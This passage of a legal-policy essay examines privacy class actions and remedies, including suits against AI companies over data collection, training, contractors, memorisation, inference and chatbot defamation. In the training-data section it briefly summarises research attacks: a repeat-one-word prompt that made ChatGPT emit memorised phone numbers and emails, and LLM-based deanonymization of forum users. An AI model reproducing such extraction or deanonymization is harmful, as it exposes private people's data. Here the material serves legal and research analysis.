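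Judge Danielle Forrest dissented. She thought a signed declaration might be enough, and that courts should give money to charities only when they cannot distribute it to class members. To show how badly such payments can go wrong, she described a case in which a court sent money from a settlement over price-fixed NASCAR souvenirs to charities including the Make-A-Wish Foundation.

If the harm was millions of separate injuries, Forrest has the better argument, because the money belongs to the people who suffered them. Payments to privacy organisations make more sense if the harm was to something that everyone shares. But then it is harder to say who should choose the organisations. The objectors complained that some of them did ideological work that many class members would oppose. The majority answered that in a class covering most of the country, some members were bound to disagree with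 any choice. That is true, but an elected legislature usually makes such choices.

### Orders, funders and control of the lawsuit

Some cases end without payment. Google settled a class action over Incognito, its browser's private mode, by deleting data and changing its policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*. An American class that seeks only a court order requiring such changes does not have to satisfy predominance, though at least one member still needs standing. The order can also help people outside the class, since a company will rarely continue a harmful practice only for them. But the company keeps the money it made before the order.

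Class members have little say in this process. In an opt-out case they can leave or object, but the lawyers and the named claimants negotiate the settlement, and a judge decides whether to approve it. In a case against Google, a court refused to certify a class for damages, and the lawyers later agreed to a settlement that changed the company's conduct. Other class members then tried to join the case to appeal over the damages. The Ninth Circuit called this "too little, too late" in April 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Panel Says Class Intervenors Came Too Late* (2026).

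Opt-in claimants choose to take part and can refuse a lawyer's terms at the start, but a funder may have more influence than any one claimant because it pays the bills and can threaten to stop. The European directive tries to limit this by forbidding funders to influence an organisation's decisions in ways that harm consumers, or to finance a case against a competitor. But it cannot make funders interested in a case that will produce no money. American lawyers who work for a share of the award have a similar reason to prefer a large payment to a strong court order.

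### Which designs reach collective harm

The main designs differ in what they can do about harm that goes beyond the members' own losses:

| Design | Who has to act | Individual proof | Effect on collective harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in group action | Every member | Each member's own damage | Adds up the losses of those who join |
| Opt-out damages class | Only those who want to leave | None if the injury is the same for all | Adds up the losses of the whole class |
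| Total award, as in UK competition law | Only those who want to leave | None, if the class as a whole lost money | Adds up losses that members could not prove separately |
| Payment to charities | Nobody beyond the named claimants | None at the payment stage | Can pay for work that also helps outsiders |
| Order sought by an approved organisation | The organisation | None | Can stop a practice that affects everyone |

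An opt-out class action can still reduce collective harm if the total damages are large enough to change a company's behaviour. But those damages are based on the members' injuries, which may be much smaller than the harm to society.

Taking away the company's profits would avoid measuring either, but Seeborg's refusal to do so in *Rodriguez* shows how hard this can be. Claimants must work out how much of a large company's revenue came from one unlawful practice, and the company holds most of the records they would need.

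A court order that an organisation obtains for everyone best fits collective harm, but it produces no award to pay lawyers or a funder. The organisation therefore needs donations, public money or other income. The Google location settlement provided some, as its 21 recipients included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and EPIC, two groups that campaign and go to court over privacy.

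## Claims against data-driven AI systems

Users and bystanders are now suing companies that build AI systems from personal data, and many of their cases depend on evidence the plaintiffs do not have. An AI system can affect people at several stages, from recording them to producing false statements about them for a stranger.

| Stage | Who is affected | Injury that is easiest to prove | Evidence often missing |
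|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Users, and people they record or write about | Recording in a private place, or a broken promise | What the company took from this person |
| Human review | People whose chats or videos contractors see | A stranger's access to something private | Which chats or videos the contractors saw |
| Training | Everyone whose data the company used | Use without permission | Whether this person's data were in the training set |
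| Memorised text | People whose details the model can repeat | Disclosure to an outsider | Whether the model repeated them to anyone |
| Inference | Anyone who has left text online | A job or loan lost because of a guess | Whether anyone made the guess and acted on it |
| False statements | Anyone the system names | Damage to reputation | Whether anyone read the statement and believed it |

### What Gemini could have read

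In 2025 two people sued Google over its AI model Gemini. They alleged that Google had at first asked people to opt in to Gemini as a "Smart" feature, but later switched it on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, according to Vivian Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends companies in such cases. The proposed class includes all US account holders whose private communications Gemini tracked after the change, according to the National Law Review.

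Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the users had not shown that Gemini had harmed them. They listed medical, financial and other information that Gemini "could have" gleaned, but did not say what it had accessed. Wise noted that they had seen no sign of their data being used, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions. She gave them 21 days to amend their complaint, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

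On the control view, Google injured these users when it changed the setting without asking, regardless of what Gemini then read. Wise required facts about the claimants' own data. Without some such requirement, people could sue over a feature that had never accessed their messages. But most of the required facts are in Google's records, which claimants can usually demand only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Californians can partly get around this problem because state law lets them ask a company what personal information it has collected about them.

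Wise also held that the users could not seek a court order, since they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. This makes an opt-out setting a defence even against people who complain that nobody asked them to opt in. An opt-out also doesn't protect people who write to Gmail users, because they cannot change the settings in someone else's account.

Illinois's biometric law provides fixed damages, so claimants don't have to prove loss, but they must still show that the company handled their data. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

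Evidence is easier to find when data leave a user's browser, because an expert can often record what a web page sends and where it goes. A suit filed in May 2026 alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google as the users typed (PPC Land, 2026). If that is true, the claimants may be able to prove it without OpenAI's records.

### Consent in the terms of service

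Companies can also argue that users agreed to the data collection. Nicholas Robinson, a Californian, said that Meta had broken an anti-hacking law by collecting his "voiceprint" when he made a call on Messenger. On 15 September 2026 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case because Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026).

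A separate voiceprint case under Illinois law continues (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). In June, a judge refused to end it because the two sides disagreed about whether Meta's systems could identify people by their voices (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*). Meta may also find it harder to establish consent in this case, because the Illinois law requires a written release.

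Terms of service help a company only if they bind the user. In August 2026 a judge in California refused to send a privacy suit against Elon Musk's company xAI to Texas, even though the company's terms required that. The sign-up and chat screens of its assistant, Grok, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling was about where the case should be heard, but users could make the same argument if xAI claimed that the terms let it use their data.

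Children may have a stronger argument. In October 2026 a parent sued OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, and a proposed nationwide class. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes claims that the company took sensitive data from millions of children and trained its models on it. The parent says that California law makes ChatGPT's terms void for minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the suit seeks a stake in the company and restitution, which would let a court base an award on what OpenAI unjustly gained rather than on each child's loss. In federal court the children would still need to show a concrete injury, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

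### Bystanders in front of smart glasses

People who never used a product have not accepted its terms. Meta sells glasses with a camera and microphone that let wearers ask an AI system about what they see. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya had labelled footage from the glasses, including scenes of people undressing and using bathrooms. According to Fortune (2026), glasses left on a bedside table had recorded a partner who never consented.

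Customers sued Meta in March, saying it had advertised its smart glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. On 31 August they added a class of bystanders. They argue in the new complaint that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to a recording cannot have agreed to everything that happens to it afterwards. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta denies the allegations and says it filters the footage to protect people's privacy. Nobody has yet proved the claims in court.

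A buyer can point to a broken promise, which helped keep the class together in *Rodriguez v. Google*, and may argue that the glasses were worth less than they cost. A bystander has no such promise, but a recording in a bedroom closely resembles the Ninth Circuit's example of intrusion, a neighbour with a telescope. A recording of someone crossing a street resembles it much less.

Bystanders also have to find out that a recording exists. The buyer's account may link a video to the buyer, but nothing links it to a stranger in the background unless someone recognises them. A court could order Meta to search its footage for class members' faces, but that would involve more of the processing that some of them object to. The same difficulty could arise in a suit over Google's Nest security cameras. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* says the suit concerns the biometric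 data of millions of passers-by.

### Contractors who read chats

In September 2026 journalists reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and evaluate its models. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the company anonymises the chats but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Two users soon filed a proposed class action, alleging that OpenAI had misled them and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The suit is at an early stage.

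The claim is closer to a traditional invasion of privacy when a person reads the chats. OpenAI could cite *TransUnion*, in which the Supreme Court doubted that showing a file to a printing company counted as publishing it. But these contractors are hired to read the chats, whereas a printer doesn't need to read the letters it prints. A company could also argue that a chat without a name cannot embarrass anyone. That argument is persuasive for a chat about a pasta recipe, but much less so for one that mentions the writer's employer, town and rare illness.

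The users would still have to show whose chats the contractors read. If OpenAI has removed the link between a chat and its author, the users would have trouble identifying a class, as in *Magnite*. A claim about a misleading promise, as in *Rodriguez*, would avoid some of this difficulty.

In Europe, users could also complain that they were not told about the contractors. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the CJEU has held that the company collecting the data must inform people. A breach of that duty alone would not entitle users to compensation, but they could claim it if learning of the contractors upset them.

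### Proof that a person's data were used in training

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model so that the model gets better at predicting text. Someone whose messages were in the training data usually sees no effect, and the model contains no list of its sources.

Researchers have tried to determine whether a passage was in a model's training data using "membership inference", which tests whether the model assigns the passage a higher probability than similar text it was not trained on. Michael Duan and colleagues tried several versions on language models with known training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In most settings, the tests did little better than guessing. One reason is that developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and may use each passage only once or twice, so most passages have little effect on the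 model. People also repeat one another's phrases, so a model may assign a high probability to a message that was not in its training data.

The best evidence is therefore the developer's own record of what it used. A company that trains on its users' chats may have a fairly complete record, since each chat belongs to an account. The record is likely to be worse for text copied from the web, where one person may have written under several names.

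Even if a person proves that a company used their data, the company can say that the data made no difference. If the maker of an AI assistant removed one user's chats from a training set of 20 million, the model would be almost exactly as good. The company could truthfully say this about each user, although the chats as a whole may be very valuable. A court that measured the company's gain user by user would find almost nothing to award, so a claim for the company's profits makes sense only on behalf of the whole group.

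### Text that a model can repeat

Models sometimes store recognisable text from their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with $200 worth of queries. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

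A person whose phone number appears in such a passage has unusually good proof that the number was in the training data. The passage is weaker proof of injury, because the researchers used a deliberate attack on an older model, and ordinary users may never have seen the number. If only the claimant has made the model produce it, a court might respond as one did to the shopper whose receipt showed too many digits but had been seen only by him and his lawyers.

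The company's logs could show whether the model had repeated the number to anyone else. Someone who received unwanted calls would also have to rule out other sources, since most of what models learn from the web is still available there. A secret told only to an AI assistant has fewer possible sources, so a leak would be easier to trace.

### Guessing traits from ordinary comments

A model can also infer personal details that people have not stated. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models guess traits such as age, sex, location, occupation and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example, a writer complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly named the city.

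GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times as fast. But they scored the guesses against answers from people who had read the same profiles, and they left out traits the readers were unsure about. The 85% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on traits that left some clue, and GPT-4 would probably do worse on a random person.

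A more recent experiment tried to identify the writers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues matched accounts with other profiles of the same people, for example by linking users of the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn pages. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, their system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

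These results weaken the common defence that data without a name cannot hurt anyone. They also mean that people who refuse to use any AI product can still be exposed by old forum posts or by what others write about them, which is a form of data spillover.

A system's ability to guess a trait does not show that anyone used it to do so, and under the reasoning in the Gemini case, the ability alone would not be an injury. The best claims would come from people who lost something because of a guess, such as a job applicant rejected after software suggested that she was pregnant. She would need the employer's records to prove that the guess led to the rejection. In Europe, a guess can be enough if it causes damage, as one man said it did when the Austrian postal service estimated his political leanings.

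### False statements about real people

Language models also produce false statements. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the response wrongly stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against him, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and Walters accepted that he had suffered no actual damage. OpenAI had also warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

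An AI system may give each person a different answer, so a victim who sees a false statement cannot be sure that anyone else saw it. But the company may keep a record of every answer, while newspaper readers leave no such record of what they read. If hundreds of people asked about the victim and received the same accusation, the case for applying libel law's presumption of harm is strong. If only the victim asked, the statement is closer to the unsent letter in a desk drawer described in *TransUnion*.

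The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, whether or not anyone else reads it. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely said a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered two of his children. The answer mixed this with true details, including his home town. Holmen could ask a regulator to act even if nobody else had seen the answer, but to get compensation he would have to show that it had caused him damage, such as a well-founded fear that others would believe it.

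### A stake in Clearview AI

Clearview AI runs a search engine for faces. It has copied photographs from public websites and used AI to turn each face into a set of measurements, so a customer with a photograph of a stranger can find other pictures of that person. Several class actions followed a newspaper investigation in January 2020. A subclass of Illinois residents sued under the state's biometric law, and residents of California, New York and Virginia sued under weaker state laws. Everyone else in the database could only claim unjust enrichment and ask for a declaration.

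Illinois has about 13 million residents, so at $1,000 each, their claims alone could have reached $13 billion. Clearview was worth about $225 million, and the mediator, a retired judge, said it could not pay even tens of millions. In 2023 the two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, or about $51.75 million at that valuation, if Clearview went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the settlement's approval.

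Each Illinois resident would get ten shares in this fund, each resident of the other three states five, and everyone else one. If all 340 million Americans were in the database and claimed, an Illinois resident would receive about 70 cents and someone in Texas about seven cents, before lawyers' fees. If only 1% claimed, those amounts would be about $70 and $7.

None of the eight original class representatives accepted the Clearview settlement. The class's lead lawyers said that those representatives' own lawyers had preferred other strategies, including a settlement that only restricted Clearview's conduct, or bankrupting the company. The lead lawyers found four new representatives. Biometric Update reports 16 formal objections and opposition from 23 state attorneys general, but a trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

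Two class members appealed. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented them, says the deal effectively required people to endorse the activity they were suing over. Class members would earn more if Clearview scanned more faces, and the deal did not require it to stop. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval, but for a different reason. Judge Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that nobody had represented only the people who would receive one share. The representatives all came from states whose residents would get five or ten shares, so they had no reason to bargain for a fairer split.

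Hamilton saw no fundamental problem with paying a class in equity or with leaving Clearview's business unchanged. The nationwide claims were weak because the photographs were already public, and an earlier settlement had barred Clearview from giving most private customers access. He thought legislators should weigh the dangers of face search against its use in solving crimes and clearing innocent people. The case went back to the trial court, where the parties can negotiate again.

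A stake in the company is a sensible way to collect from a business with little cash if the injury is a loss that money can repair. It makes much less sense if the injury is the existence of the database, since the settlement would give millions of people a reason to want the database to grow. The children suing OpenAI are asking for a similar stake, but OpenAI is far richer, so a lack of cash could not justify it.

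The ruling also matters for other AI cases because one set of lawyers may not be able to divide a settlement among people whose claims differ. For example, users whose secrets a model has repeated have a much stronger claim than users whose chats were only used to train it, and buyers of smart glasses have different claims from bystanders.

### European rules on AI training and liability

European regulators have had to decide whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model does not, because it stores statistical relationships between word fragments rather than the original text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those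 data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, and developers must document their claims that a model is anonymous.

The Board also accepted that "legitimate interests" can justify training without consent. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, so training on private chats is harder to justify than training on public posts.

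If a developer trained a model unlawfully, whether later use is lawful depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the original breach may make later use unlawful too, and another company that adopts the model should check how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, provided that the operation involves no other personal data. A developer could therefore break the law during training and still lawfully use the model, though it could face a fine or claims over the training.

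In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In urgent proceedings, the court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest, that a less intrusive method would not work as well, and that users could object or make their posts private. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's urgent application against the training because the foundation had waited too long to apply.

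The organisations did not have to prove that anyone had suffered a loss, so they could challenge the training before it did any harm. But the right to object works best for Facebook users, because a person who has never joined may not know that a friend has posted about them.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to help people prove claims about AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The proposal could have helped someone like the rejected job applicant, but it would not have made loss of control a new kind of damage.

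The new Product Liability Directive will not fill this gap for most privacy claims, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It also lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect or a causal link when a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove.

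According to the directive's recitals, privacy infringements should not by themselves trigger liability. So a user could claim under the directive if a defective AI assistant deleted their family photographs, but would normally have to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR if it showed the photographs to a stranger. Someone who developed clinical depression after the leak might be able to claim under both.

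### Twenty million users under four rules

To compare four possible rules for the AI assistant trained on private chats, suppose that:

- 1,000 users can each prove a financial loss of $5,000;
- 2 million confided something sensitive, such as an illness;
- outside contractors read the chats of 400,000;
- training on the chats added $300 million to the company's profit.

These numbers are invented, as are the awards below, though the $100 for loss of control is close to the German guideline.

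| Rule | Who qualifies | Award each | Total if everyone claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 1,000 users | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Traditional analogue | 2 million who confided something sensitive | $250 | $500 million |
| Loss of control, if an outsider must see the chats | 400,000 users | $100 | $40 million |
| Loss of control, if unlawful training is enough | 20 million users | $100 | $2 billion |
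| Fixed sum | 20 million users | $1,000 | $20 billion |

Under the financial-loss rule, the company would pay $5 million and keep $295 million. The people with the worst losses would be fully compensated, but the company would have a strong financial incentive to do the same thing again.

The traditional-analogue rule would be hard to enforce, even though it looks tougher, because someone has to find the 2 million users. If proving what each of them confided costs $300, nobody will sue for $250. A judge might also refuse to certify the class because the individual questions would predominate over the common ones. Software could sort the chats much more cheaply, but it would have to read everyone's private chats again.

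The total owed for loss of control depends heavily on what counts as losing control. If an outsider must have seen the chats, the company still keeps most of its profit. If the unlawful training is enough, the company would owe $2 billion if everyone claimed. If no more than a tenth did, as in the Morrisons case, it would pay at most $200 million, which is less than it gained.

The fixed sum of $1,000 per user needs the least individual proof, because the company's own records show whose chats it used. But the total of $20 billion is nearly 67 times the company's $300 million profit. A court could take away that profit by awarding only $15 per user. If companies had to pay for only one in four such violations, a deterrent payment would be four times as large, or $60 per user. A payment of $1,000 would be right only if the company had about a 1.5% chance of having to pay, or if the harm to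 users and society was much greater than its profit.

All four rules leave out most of the people whom users mentioned in their chats.

### Paying money or deleting the model

A court or regulator could instead make the company delete the trained model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete photographs from closed accounts and the models it had built with users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board likewise says regulators can order a company to erase a dataset or a model if a milder measure would not work and the order is proportionate.

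Deletion protects the people mentioned in the chats as well as the users, and it stops the company from earning more from the data. But it doesn't compensate a user who has already lost a job, and it lets the company keep what it has earned. A court that wanted to repair past harm and prevent more would need to order both deletion and payment.

The easiest remedy is to delete the stored chats without changing the model. That removes the risk that hackers or contractors will read them later, but the model may still repeat what it memorised. A filter can block some answers that contain this information, but it doesn't remove the information from the model.

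Developers can also try "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it no longer uses particular data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with several such methods still retained, on average, 21% of the material that was meant to be removed. The share rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run. A court that accepted unlearning would therefore need someone to test the result, including after compression.

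Training a new model without the chats is the most reliable method. Suppose it costs $100 million and takes the assistant offline for a month. The developer's direct cost is $5 per user, much less than most of the possible awards. But if each user, including those who never minded the training, would pay $10 to avoid the interruption, users would lose another $200 million in total. A court could reduce this loss by giving the developer time to build a replacement before deleting the old model.

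Delay can also make a deletion order less effective. AI companies replace their models often, while a privacy case can take years, as *Rodriguez* did. By the time a court orders a model deleted, the company may have retired it and used its output to train a newer one. The order would then have almost no effect on the company unless it covered the newer model too. But the more successor models the order covered, the more lawful work it would destroy along with the unlawful part.

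Asking for permission first would avoid much of this, but it would also reduce the training data. If only a tenth of users agreed, the company would train on the chats of 2 million people instead of 20 million. The assistant might improve more slowly, and it might work less well for people who write differently from those who agreed. A large developer could pay users to take part or buy other data, but a small one might have to use a larger company's model, which would leave fewer companies holding more of everyone's data.
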